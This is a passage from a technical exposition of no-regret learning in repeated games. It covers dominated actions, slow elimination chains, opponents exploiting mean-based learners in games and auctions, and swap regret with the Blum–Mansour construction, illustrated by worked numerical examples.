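A less lucky start takes longer. If one player begins with A⁻ and the other with B⁻, the first earns −0.2. Her regrets are then 1.2 for B, 1.0 for B⁻ and 0.2 for A, so she plays the dominated B⁻ with probability 42% in round 2. But she eventually stops playing copies, because regret matching drives her largest regret per round to zero. Once it stays below 0.1, the best action would have earned less than 0.1 more per round than she did. She plays only actions that would have earned more than she did, so each is within 0.1 of the best. A copy never is, because its original always earns 0.2 more.

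The same argument applies to any strictly dominated action and any rule that plays only actions with positive regret. Such a rule can't follow the alternating schedule, because every action has negative regret under that schedule and the rule would repeat its default action. If the default were a copy, its original would gain 0.2 of total regret per round until that regret became positive. The scheduled rule of Piliouras and colleagues avoids this by continuing to alternate when no action has positive regret. The no-regret condition allows this because it only limits how large regret may become, so a learner can play anything while its regret is negative.

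Hedge is outside this class because it gives positive probability to every action, even those with negative regret. In a remark at the end of their proof, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk extend the theorem to exponential weights with a learning rate that shrinks more slowly than 1/t. The rate √(8 ln K / t) satisfies this condition.

For Hedge with a fixed rate, the count of dominated plays works as it did for a single learner. Whatever the other player does, A's total payoff grows by 0.2 more than A⁻'s in every round, and the same holds for B and B⁻. With four actions and 10,000 rounds, Hedge plays a dominated copy about 104 times, nearly always in the early rounds, while the scheduled rule plays one in all 10,000 rounds.

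Other mean-based learners abandon the copies too, because A⁻ trails A by γT, the threshold in the definition of mean-based learning, after 5γT rounds. Kolumbus and Nisan have a related result for games in general. They define a subset of the coarse correlated equilibria, which they call co-undominated, and show that mean-based learners can converge only to equilibria in that subset. They use this result to predict prices in auctions.

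Low regret alone doesn't establish that an agent avoids dominated actions, as Piliouras and colleagues correctly say. This matters for Hartline's proposal to assume no-regret when reasoning about sellers' software. An economist can rule out the toll-paying pattern if she knows that a program runs Hedge or regret matching, but not if she knows only that it has low regret. Piliouras and colleagues also cite the special algorithms of Wang and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues as a sign that ordinary no-regret learning has trouble with dominated actions. But those algorithms address chains of elimination like the one in the used-car market, which are a harder task than the coordination game.

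### Actions that become dominated only after others have gone

Wu and colleagues study how slow such chains can be in a game they call Diamond in the Rough. Each of two players picks a number from 1 to K and earns that number, unless it is too high compared with the other player's. The row player may go at most one above the column player, and the column player may not go above the row player at all. Anyone who breaks the limit loses c points. With K = 3 and c = 10, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

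| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −10 | 1, −10 |
| Row plays 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −10 |
| Row plays 3 | −10, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

(Wu and colleagues divide all the payoffs by the larger of K and c, which changes none of the comparisons.)

At the start, the only strictly dominated action is the row player's 1, which always earns less than 2. Once it is removed, the column player earns more from 2 than from 1 in both remaining rows. Once the column player's 1 is also removed, 3 is better than 2 for the row player, and then for the column player. Both end up at 3, the best outcome for each of them. With K actions each, the chain has 2K − 2 steps.

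The trouble is that each action builds up a large deficit while it is still a bad choice. Suppose both players choose whichever action has the highest total so far, as Hedge approximately does, except that the row player spends the first ten rounds on 1. In those rounds, the column player's action 2 would have lost 10 points each time while action 1 earned 1, so 2 falls 110 points behind. After the row player moves to 2, the column player's action 2 is better by just one point per round. It therefore needs another 110 rounds to catch up. During all 120 rounds, the row player's action 3 falls behind action 2 by 12 points a round, and it too recovers at only one point per round. The moves happen at these times:

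| Move | After round |
|---|---|
| Row player goes from 1 to 2 | 10 |
| Column player goes from 1 to 2 | 120 |
| Row player goes from 2 to 3 | 1,560 |
| Column player goes from 2 to 3 | 20,160 |

Each step takes about 12 times as long as all the earlier rounds combined. If the game had a fourth action, the row player would reach it only after round 280,680. Neither player builds up much regret, because each is playing the best fixed action so far.

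The exponential bound of Wu and colleagues covers dual averaging, a family of rules that includes Hedge. If K is at least 3, c is at least 3K², and the learning rate never increases, then with probability at least 1/4, one of the two players never plays K in the first 3^(K−2) rounds. That is about 6,600 rounds for K = 10 and 387 million for K = 20. The result holds even when both players know the expected payoff of every action in every round.

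Cohen and colleagues had remarked that Hedge eventually removes every action in such a chain. The theorem is consistent with this because it concerns only how long the removal takes.

The following 144 rounds of the game with K = 3 and c = 10 show why rules with low swap regret can be just as slow:

| Row plays | Column plays | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 132 |

If the row player replaced every 2 with a 3, she would gain one point in each of 132 rounds and lose 12 in each of the other 11, for a net gain of zero. If the column player replaced every 1 with a 2, he would gain one point in each of 11 rounds and lose 11 in the remaining one, also for a net gain of zero. The only replacement that helps is changing the row player's single 1 to a 2, which gains her one point. So the players' combined swap regret over the 144 rounds is one point, and neither ever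 plays 3.

The strictly dominated action is played rarely here, as low swap regret requires, but often enough to justify the column player's occasional 1s, which in turn keep the row player from trying 3. In a longer game, each further link in this chain can make the dominated action more than ten times rarer, so the remaining swap regret can be tiny. For K = 10 and c = 10, Wu and colleagues prove that players can be within a billionth of a point per round of a correlated equilibrium without ever playing 10, while earning at most half of what they would earn at the equilibrium. With the best swap-regret bound they cite, learners need about 10 trillion rounds to guarantee that precision.

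Expected utility theory doesn't require a player to complete this chain. An agent who thinks the column player will probably play 1 is right to choose 2 over 3. To rule out 2, she has to believe that the column player has worked out that she won't play 1, and each further step needs another such belief about the other player's reasoning. So a slow learner here fails a standard that requires both coherence and confidence in the other player's rationality. Both players would still get higher payoffs at the end of the chain.

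### Discounting old payoffs

Exp3-DH, the discounting rule of Wu and colleagues, slightly shrinks every action's accumulated total in each round before adding the newest payoff estimate, so a payoff from round s has weight (s/t)^β in round t. Wu and colleagues recommend setting β to about the number of steps in the chain. A learner who doesn't know that number can use the total number of actions across all players instead.

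In the game with K = 3, the chain has four steps, so β = 4. Once the number of rounds played has doubled, an old payoff counts for a sixteenth of its original value. With K = 10 and β = 18, it counts for less than a hundred-thousandth. This discounting removes most of the deficit that Hedge would take thousands of rounds to recover.

The theorem for Exp3-DH gives the time by which each step is complete as a multiple of the time for the previous step. For K = 10 and c = 10, that multiple is about 1.26, while with almost no discounting it would be about 81. The total time stays polynomial because 1.26 is so close to 1.

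In simulations with noisy bandit feedback, Exp3-DH did far better than five other algorithms, including one designed for low swap regret. In a game with 20 actions and a 38-step chain, the other algorithms had completed only five or six steps after 100 million rounds.

Reacting so strongly to recent payoffs can increase regret. Exp3-DH adds each new payoff estimate at full weight, as Hedge would with a learning rate of 1. On the alternating sequence where Follow the Leader did badly, Hedge at that rate earns about 0.38 per round, while either fixed action earns 0.5. Its regret over 10,000 rounds is more than 1,200, compared with about 30 at Hedge's standard rate.

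## An opponent who profits from a predictable learner

In Diamond in the Rough, payoffs from early rounds delayed both players for thousands of rounds, though neither had planned it. An opponent who knows that a learner chooses actions by their running payoff totals can cause such a delay on purpose and profit from it.

### The Stackelberg value

That profit is measured against what the opponent could earn from a player who works out her best reply instead of learning it. The usual baseline is the Stackelberg value. This is the most the opponent can earn per round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, if the other player then chooses her best reply and breaks ties in the opponent's favour. Deng and colleagues point out that this value is never lower than what the opponent would earn in a Nash equilibrium, and is often higher.

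They use the following game to show that a learner can concede more than this. The opponent chooses Up or Down, the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right, and each cell gives the opponent's payoff first. (Payoffs here run from −2 to 2.)

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Up | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

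The opponent makes money only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Down will play Middle, which costs the opponent 2. To make Right at least as good as Middle for the learner, the opponent has to play Up at least half the time:

| Chance of Up | Learner's best reply | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Middle | −2 |
| From 50% to 99% | Right | 0 at 50%, falling to −1.96 at 99% |
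| Above 99% | Left | 0 |

The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

### Five hundred Ups, then five hundred Downs

Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner plays whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, starting with Left. The opponent plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500 rounds. The totals below show what each action would have earned the learner.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next action |
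|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 999 | −494 | −1 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | |

The learner earned 5 points in the first half, lost them in the next five rounds and then earned nothing from Right, so it ended with 0. The best fixed actions, Middle and Right, would also have earned 0, so the learner's external regret was zero. But it played Right in 495 rounds when Middle would have earned 1. The opponent earned nothing for 505 rounds and 2 in each of the other 495, an average of 0.99 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

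If the learner didn't have Middle, the opponent could play Down in every round and get 2 each time. The 500 rounds of Up leave Middle with a 500-point deficit, which takes 500 rounds of Down to erase. During that time, the learner plays as if it didn't have Middle.

The opponent's gain comes entirely from the order of its moves. If it had tossed a coin in each round, Middle and Right would both have averaged 0 for the learner, and the opponent could have expected at most 0. Sorting the same moves into two blocks gives it 990 points and leaves the learner's total unchanged.

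Follow the Leader is not a no-regret rule, so the example needs checking with one that is. Hedge has the following results against the same plan. (Its learning rate is half the usual one because the learner's payoffs span two points instead of one.)

| Rounds | Opponent's average payoff | Hedge's total external regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 0.73 | 87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.89 | 274 |

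In the short game, Hedge shifts weight from Right to Left slowly, because Left is only 0.01 better when the opponent plays Up. It plays something other than Left in nearly half of the first 500 rounds, and the opponent loses 2 in each of those rounds. These losses matter much less over a million rounds.

Deng and colleagues prove that the plan works against every mean-based learner, including those with bandit feedback. Such a learner must almost always play Left once Left is clearly ahead, and Right once Left has lost its lead. Middle is too far behind to be played until the last few rounds. The opponent can choose all its moves in advance. It needs to know the payoffs and the number of rounds, but not which mean-based algorithm it faces.

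The opponent can't simply repeat the plan, however. After round 1,000, Left is 495 points behind and gains only 0.01 per round of Up, so it would need 49,500 such rounds to catch up. The learner would play Right throughout those rounds, and the opponent would lose 2 in each. A second cycle would have to be far longer than the first to make a similar average profit. In general, the opponent steers the learner's totals along a path, and Deng and colleagues left open the problem of finding the most profitable one.

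### What a no-regret learner must concede, and when it concedes no more

Against any no-regret learner, an opponent can earn at least its Stackelberg value per round, minus an arbitrarily small amount. Deng and colleagues prove this by having the opponent play its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the intended reply is strictly best for the learner. In the Up/Down game, the opponent can do this by playing Up 51% of the time. Right then pays the learner 0.02 more than Middle, and the opponent earns 0.04 less per round than its Stackelberg value. Each time the learner plays something other than Right, its expected regret rises by at least 0.02. Since its regret per round goes to zero, the share of rounds in which it plays something other than Right must also go to zero.

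This convergence can be slow. The opponent could also obtain the Stackelberg value of 0 by playing Up in every round, intending the learner to reply with Left. Left is better for the learner than Right by only 0.01, so Hedge plays other actions about 47,000 times in a million rounds, and the opponent averages −0.09. Over 100 million rounds, the opponent averages −0.009.

The theorem requires that the learner have no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some other action or mixture of other actions always matches or beats. Otherwise the opponent might want the learner to play an action that the opponent cannot make strictly best for the learner. For instance, if two actions always give the learner the same payoff, the no-regret condition does not require the learner to choose the one the opponent prefers.

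In two cases, the opponent can earn at most the Stackelberg value per round, plus an amount that vanishes as T grows. One is a constant-sum game, in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. Suppose the learner earns 1 for matching the opponent's coin, and the opponent earns 1 otherwise. If the opponent plays heads in 60% of rounds, in any order, then always playing heads would earn the learner 0.6 per round. A no-regret learner earns at least nearly that much, so the opponent earns at most slightly more than 0.4. The opponent's best mix is 50% heads, which earns 0.5, the Stackelberg value. The same proof works for other constant-sum games, where the minimax theorem shows that the best mix earns exactly the Stackelberg value.

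The other case is a game in which the learner has only two actions, A and B. Replacing A with B would gain the learner its external regret against always playing B, and replacing B with A would gain its external regret against always playing A. Exchanging the two would gain the sum of these amounts. So if external regret per round vanishes, swap regret per round does too, and Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with low swap regret concedes no more than the Stackelberg value. The profitable replacement in the Up/Down game, playing Middle instead of Right while keeping Left, requires a third action.

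### How much more an opponent can get

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, found the most an opponent can earn against a no-regret learner. Among all patterns of joint play in which the learner has no external regret, whatever the opponent's regret, they choose the one with the highest payoff for the opponent. A linear program finds it quickly. In the Up/Down game, this pattern pairs Up with Left in 49.75% of rounds and Down with Right in the rest, which earns the opponent 1.005 per round. The simple plan of 500 Ups and 500 Downs earned 0.99.

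The proof that some no-regret learner concedes the full amount uses a scheduled rule with a fallback, like the one that made drivers pay a useless toll.

Mean-based learners sometimes concede less than that. Suppose that, in the coordination game, each letter has a copy that lowers its user's payoff by 0.2, and the opponent receives the 0.2 that the learner loses. The opponent alternates between A and B, while a scheduled learner alternates between their copies. The learner earns 0.8 per round and has no external regret, while the opponent earns 1.2. The Stackelberg value is only 1, because a player who replies optimally never uses a copy. Mean-based learners soon stop using copies too, so the opponent can't average more than 1 against them in the long run. Brown and colleagues prove that in some games this happens with every mean-based no-regret learner.

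All of these results assume that the opponent knows the learner's payoffs. Otherwise it has to infer them from the learner's replies, which is harder when the learner bases its choices on running totals. Brown and colleagues construct games in which an opponent can approach the Stackelberg value in a polynomial number of rounds against any learner with low swap regret, but needs exponentially many against a particular mean-based learner. To see that learner's best reply to a new move, the opponent has to repeat the move until it outweighs the learner's whole history, so each observation takes longer than the last by a constant factor.

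### Selling to a buyer who learns

The study of such exploitation began with auctions. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2018), Mark Braverman, Jieming Mao, Jon Schneider and Matt Weinberg considered a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. Each round, a new value for the buyer is drawn from a distribution the seller knows, but only the buyer sees the value. The seller sets the rules of that round's auction, and the buyer chooses a bid.

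*Mean-Based Algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) describes how the seller can exploit a mean-based buyer. The seller starts with low prices, which make aggressive bids look profitable, and then raises the prices. The buyer keeps bidding aggressively because her past profits still outweigh her recent losses.

For example, suppose the item is worth $1 or $2 to the buyer with equal probability, and there are 1,200 rounds. In each round she decides whether to take the item before she learns the price, much as a bidder bids before learning what the auction will charge. She bases this decision on the total that taking the item would have earned so far, keeping a separate total for each value. The seller gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges $4.

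| After round | Price since the previous row | Total from taking the item if it is worth $2 | Total from taking the item if it is worth $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $0 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 800 | $4 | 800 | 0 |
| 1,200 | $4 | 0 | −1,200 |

When the item is worth $1, the buyer stops taking it after round 800. When it is worth $2, she takes it until the end. The seller collects $4 in each of 200 rounds and then in about half of the remaining 400, which comes to $1,600, or $1.33 per round. With a fixed price it could collect at most $1 per round, by selling at $1 every time or at $2 half the time. The buyer pays $1,600 for items worth $1,600 to her, so her net gain is zero. Never taking the item would also have earned her zero, and always taking it would have earned her no more, so she has no external regret.

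The item's average value is $1.50, and Hartline reports that a seller with a better scheme can extract all of it from a mean-based buyer. The most a seller can earn from a buyer who replies optimally is the Stackelberg value, which economists call the monopoly revenue in this setting. According to Deng and colleagues, Braverman and his coauthors also showed that a seller can earn at least the monopoly revenue from any no-regret buyer, and no more than that from some of them. Cai and colleagues later extended the full-extraction result to several buyers.

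Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, studied whether a rival bidder would have the same power as a seller in auctions where the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid, a common format for online advertising. They found that the answer depends on whether the learner's value for the item varies.

Rubinstein and Zhao show that if that value is fixed and publicly known, a rival can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against a learner that is both mean-based and no-regret, even by trying to train it to bid low. They rewrite the rival's bids in advance, setting those that could not profitably win to zero, and show that this barely lowers the rival's earnings. The learner's best fixed bid against the rewritten bids is essentially zero. The rival can't earn more than it would if the learner always bid zero, which is what it earns when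 the learner replies optimally to its overall mix of bids. By definition, this is at most the Stackelberg value.

If the learner's value is private and varies from round to round, there are auctions in which the rival can earn much more than the Stackelberg value, whichever mean-based algorithm the learner uses. Mansour and colleagues proved in 2022 that a learner can prevent this by keeping low a stronger form of swap regret designed for players with private information. Rubinstein and Zhao prove that this is generally necessary. If a learner doesn't keep this regret low in a game where no private value is vanishingly rare, there is some game in which an opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value against that learner.

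### Is a predictable learner worse off?

Durmann and Kleber object to concluding that mean-based learners perform badly from the fact that an opponent can exploit them. They analyze the Up/Down game phase by phase and show that the learner's external regret per round goes to zero. In their view, such algorithms are better described as "predictable" than as "exploitable". An opponent who knows what a player will do next has an advantage, but the player may be no worse off and may even gain.

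They are right about external regret, as Hedge's 274 points over a million rounds confirm. But whether the learner lost anything depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the opponent's moves are held fixed, the learner missed 495 points by playing Right instead of Middle. However, an opponent facing a learner that switched to Middle quickly would have had no reason to play Down. It could have played Up throughout, and the learner would have earned 0.01 per round, or 10 points. So the learner's predictability gave the opponent 990 points and cost the learner 10 at most. (Regret measures that count an opponent's reactions make this second comparison, and a later section takes them up.)

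More generally, a learner with no external regret earns at least as much as it would by playing its best single reply to the opponent's overall mix of moves. Reordering the same moves can't push it below that level, but the opponent may also change the mix, and the auction example shows how the learner can then lose. The seller's prices averaged $2, and a buyer facing a constant price of $2 would also have earned nothing. But if the item were worth $1 slightly more often than $2, the seller's best fixed price would be $1, and a buyer who replied optimally would keep nearly 50 cents per round. A mean-based buyer facing the two-stage prices would lose all of that, but the seller would gain only about 33 cents per round, because the buyer would sometimes go without an item that she values.

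In other games both players gain. Suppose the Up/Down game is changed so that Right pays the learner 0.5 under Down, and the opponent has a third move, Out, which pays it 1 and the learner 0 whatever the learner does. The opponent's best commitment is then to play Out in every round. But against a learner that follows past totals, the opponent can play Up for the first third of the rounds and Down for the rest. Middle's total stays below Right's until the end, so the opponent averages about 1.33 and the learner about 0.33. The learner does better than if it had replied optimally, because the opponent would then have played Out in every round.

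Durmann and Kleber cite studies of price competition and other repeated games in which the learner benefits along with the opponent. The opponent can't beat the Stackelberg value in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In games where the opponent can beat it, the players' combined payoff may rise or fall, so the opponent's extra profit alone doesn't show whether the learner gained or lost.

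Coherence alone wouldn't protect a player from the plan of 500 Ups and 500 Downs either. Suppose an expected utility maximiser believes that the opponent draws each move independently, with fixed but unknown odds. After 500 Ups and 100 Downs, she estimates the chance of Up at about 83%, so she plays Right, as the learner does. Her estimate stays above 50% until the last round, and she never plays Middle in the second half. To avoid this, she needs a prior that allows for the opponent changing its behaviour, which expected utility theory doesn't require.

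Two players' shared gains can also come from people outside the game. Hartline describes markets where the only equilibrium has every seller charging a low price. If one seller commits to a high price, the others do best by charging medium-high prices. All the sellers then earn more, and their customers pay the difference.

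## Swap regret: what it removes and what it costs

External regret does not count the 495 points that the learner missed by playing Right in the Up/Down game, or the penalties that two players incurred forever in the coordination game. Swap regret counts both because it allows a separate replacement for each action. Hartline relays an intuition from Camara and colleagues that a learner that plays different actions in different rounds has some way of telling those rounds apart, and that low swap regret means it could not have used this information much better.

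### The formula

Let p_i(t) be the probability of action i in round t, and u_i(t) its payoff. Then

external regret = max over j of [ Σ_i Σ_t p_i(t) × (u_j(t) − u_i(t)) ],

swap regret = Σ_i max over j of [ Σ_t p_i(t) × (u_j(t) − u_i(t)) ].

The only difference is the position of the maximum. External regret uses one alternative j for the whole game, while swap regret finds the best j for each action i. In the Up/Down game, the learner played two actions:

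| Learner's action | Rounds | Left would earn | Middle would earn | Right would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 to 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| Right | 506 to 1,000 | −495 | 495 | 0 |
| Total | | −495 | 0 | 0 |

The learner earned 0 in each block. The best column total is 0, so external regret is 0. The best entry is 0 in the first row and 495 in the second, so swap regret is 495. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because the swaps it considers include replacing every action with the same alternative.

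### One learner for each action

Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, turned any no-regret rule into one with low swap regret. Their construction works like this:

1. Run K copies of a no-regret rule such as Hedge, one for each action.
2. In each round, collect the probabilities that each copy gives to the K actions, and write them as the K rows of a matrix.
3. Find the stationary distribution of the matrix. This is a set of probabilities p with the property that drawing a copy according to p, and then an action from that copy's row, gives each action i with probability p_i again. One always exists and is quick to compute. Play according to p.
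4. When the payoffs arrive, multiply them all by p_i and give the result to copy i.

Suppose there are three actions and the matrix in some round is this:

| Copy | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Stationary probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for A | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| for B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| for C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The learner plays A with probability 0.5, which equals 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20. If the payoffs are then 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 1 for C, the learner's expected payoff is 0.48. The copy for A receives the payoffs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and its row has an expected payoff of 0.156 on them. The expected payoffs of the copies for B and C are 0.18 and 0.144. The three amounts add up to the learner's 0.48, and the two totals match in every round because the learner plays the stationary distribution.

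The copy for A receives payoffs weighted by p_A, so always playing, say, C would have earned it what the learner would have earned by playing C in place of A. The copy is no-regret, so it earns nearly that much. The same holds for every copy, so the learner's swap regret is at most the sum of the K copies' external regrets.

The Up/Down game has K = 3 actions, T = 1,000 rounds and a payoff range of h = 2. Adding up Hartline's bound for each copy gives 398, and a refinement, 2h√(T K ln K), gives about 230. Both are well below 495, so a learner of this kind cannot have played as the table shows.

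If the learner knows T, the earlier proof for Hedge gives an even smaller constant. The start-up term (ln K)/η appears K times, but the noise term ηT/8 appears only once, because the copies split each round's payoffs. The bound is then h√(T K ln K / 2), or 81. Where the calculations below rely on a bound, they use Hartline's larger figure.

Hartline also explains why the 500 Ups and 500 Downs fail against such a learner. Suppose it has played only Left up to round 505. The copy for Left has seen the whole history, and the copy for Right has seen almost nothing. When the learner moves to Right, a single round of Down puts Middle ahead by a point in the record for Right. The learner soon moves on to Middle, which costs the opponent 2 per round. (Copies of Hedge play some Right in the early rounds too, so their switch is slower.)

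### Dominated actions become rare

Suppose one action's payoff is always at least δ lower than that of a particular alternative. Replacing the action with that alternative would gain at least δ each time the learner played it. Swap regret is at least the total gain from this replacement, so the learner plays the dominated action at most (swap regret)/δ times. The same limit holds if a mixture of actions dominates by at least δ, because some single action in the mixture gains at least as much as the mixture does over those rounds. Blum and Mansour prove this in their textbook chapter for all the dominated actions taken together.

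In the coordination game, the players who alternated between penalised copies each had a swap regret of 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. With four actions and payoffs between −0.2 and 1, the bound on swap regret over that many rounds is 565. A learner that meets the bound can play penalised copies at most 2,826 times in 10,000 rounds (28%) and at most about 28,000 times in a million (under 3%).

A learner with low swap regret can still play dominated actions early on. Suppose a learner earns 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B in every round and runs two copies of Hedge. Both copies start with equal probabilities, so it plays B half the time in round 1. Solving the two copies' equations in continuous time gives about ln 3 / (η × gap) plays of B over a long game, compared with ln 2 / (η × gap) for plain Hedge. At the learning rate that suits Hedge over 10,000 rounds, that is 467 plays instead of 295. At the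 higher rate that suits the two-copy construction, it is 330. The number still grows with √T. Low swap regret therefore rules out permanent use of dominated actions, but the construction may increase early use by a learner that, like Hedge, already avoids them in the long run.

### What an opponent can still earn

Deng and colleagues proved that low swap regret limits an opponent to the Stackelberg value. Hartline's version of the proof also shows how fast the opponent's advantage over that value disappears.

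Sort the rounds by the learner's action, and look at those in which it played Right. The opponent used some mix of moves in them. If Right was a best reply to that mix, the opponent averaged no more than its Stackelberg value in those rounds, because it could have committed to the same mix in public and got the same average. If Right fell short of the best reply by ρ per round, the opponent may have done better, but by at most C × ρ, where C is a constant that depends on the game. Now do the same for every other action. The average shortfall over all rounds is the swap regret per round, so the opponent's average is at most

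Stackelberg value + C × (swap regret / T).

In the Up/Down game, C is 2. If the opponent plays Up with probability p below one half while the learner plays Right, the learner loses 1 − 2p per round by not playing Middle, and the opponent earns twice that, 2 − 4p. This is why the opponent made 990 points from a learner with a swap regret of 495. The table compares the opponent's average against Hedge when it plays Ups followed by Downs with the most that any plan could earn from a learner with Hartline's swap-regret bound.

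| Rounds | Earned from Hedge | Limit with low swap regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.73 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.89 | 0.015 |

Over 1,000 rounds, the guarantee is no better than what Hedge already conceded. Over a million rounds the difference is large.

The constant C can be very large in other games. In one of Hartline's examples, the opponent earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns 0.01 if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, and C is 100. Suppose the opponent plays Up for a million rounds against a learner running two copies of Hedge, with a learning rate set for payoffs between 0 and 1. The learner plays Left about 33,000 times before it settles on Right, so it loses about 330 points and the opponent gains about 33,000.

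Low swap regret is also necessary to keep an opponent from earning more than the Stackelberg value. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) start with any learning rule and any sequence of payoffs on which its swap regret is R. They then build a game in which the opponent's moves reproduce those payoffs, and the opponent's payoff in each round is half of what the learner would have gained from the best set of replacements. A player who replies optimally can't gain from a replacement, so the Stackelberg value is at most 0. Against the learning rule, the opponent plays the moves that reproduce the sequence and earns R/2. Vanishing swap regret is therefore both necessary and sufficient to prevent this kind of exploitation, at least when the payoffs are public knowledge.

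### Correlated equilibrium and calibrated forecasts

In a correlated equilibrium, no player can expect to gain by switching actions after hearing the mediator's recommendation, a condition that a coarse correlated equilibrium need not meet. Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −6 to each player for a tie.

Suppose the mediator tells one player to play Scissors and the other to play Paper, and each player is equally likely to get either. Each player averages 0. Always playing Rock would also average 0, while always playing Paper would average −3.5 and always playing Scissors −2.5, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears "Paper" knows that the other has Scissors and would win by switching to Rock, so the pattern is not a correlated equilibrium. If the mediator instead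 chooses evenly among all six untied pairs, a player who hears "Paper" is equally likely to face Rock or Scissors. Paper then averages 0, Rock −2.5 and Scissors −3.5, so she follows the advice, and the pattern is a correlated equilibrium.

The link to learning is the same as for external regret and coarse correlated equilibria. If the mediator draws from the record of past rounds, a player who replaces recommendations can gain at most her swap regret divided by T.

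Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra linked correlated equilibrium to calibrated forecasts in 1997. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she announced 30%, and likewise for every other number she uses. Suppose she announced 30% on 100 days and it rained on 50 of them. Replacing each "30%" with "50%" would have cut her squared error by 0.04 per day, or 4 in total. Her miscalibration is a swap regret, with forecasts as the actions and squared error as the loss.

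A player can forecast the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. If her forecasts are calibrated, the opponent's actual mix of moves in the rounds with a given forecast matches that forecast. Her action was then a best reply to what happened in those rounds, so her swap regret is low. The expected utility maximiser in the last section is not calibrated, since she still put the chance of Up at 83% after 100 Downs, and Up never came again.

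### A slower learner

To guarantee an external regret of 0.01 per round with 1,000 actions, Hedge needs about 276,000 rounds by Hartline's bound. The Blum–Mansour construction needs about 276 million rounds to guarantee the same swap regret, and it keeps a million running totals where Hedge keeps 1,000. Under bandit feedback, Blum and Mansour prove a swap regret bound of order K√(K T ln K), and they report that Stoltz later removed a factor of √K.

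The construction is slow because each copy receives only a share of each payoff. Suppose there are ten actions and nine of them pay 0.1 less than the best in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge plays the nine worse actions about 540 times in total. Ten copies of Hedge at the same learning rate play them about 2,860 times. Raising the learning rate by a factor of √10, which minimises the construction's bound, reduces this to about 900 times.

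This can matter in play against other learners. Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, had Hedge and a Blum–Mansour learner built from it play 1,000-round games against each other and against themselves, with 100 runs of each pairing. The games included auctions with bids in steps of 0.05 for an item worth 1, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to match but each prefers a different way of matching. These are the first player's average payoffs per round:

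| Game | Hedge against Hedge | Low-swap against Hedge | Hedge against low-swap | Low-swap against low-swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Second-price auction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| First-price auction | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that switching from Hedge to the low-swap-regret learner usually lowers a player's payoff. Their results for Battle of the Sexes and the second-price auction fit this conclusion, but in the first-price auction the switch raised the payoff, probably because slower learners take longer to bid the price up.

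They attribute the differences to the speed of learning. In Battle of the Sexes, both players start at random. Hedge settles on its preferred action first, and the slower player then does best by matching it. To correct for this, they multiplied the low-swap learner's learning rate by the number of actions. With two actions, the two learners' payoffs became nearly equal, at 0.53 to 0.55 when they played each other. In the auctions, which have about 20 possible bids, the correction made the low-swap learner the faster one, and it earned 0.16 against Hedge's 0.03 in the second-price auction. This overshoot agrees with the calculation for a single better action, where the construction with 20 actions and a rate 20 times as high plays bad actions less than half as often as Hedge.

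These experiments provide little evidence about the guarantees themselves. The learning rate in the table was about nine times the one that minimises Hedge's bound for two actions and 1,000 rounds, and no player tried to exploit another. Xu and colleagues searched random games for effects that speed alone could not explain. With up to five actions per player, they found no difference above 0.1 per round. With seven, they found rare games that favoured one rule or the other by about that much, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

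*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021) proves that when all learners use the Blum–Mansour algorithm, swap regret grows only like a power of log T, instead of the worst-case √T. The result does not cover an opponent who plays differently.

### Very many actions

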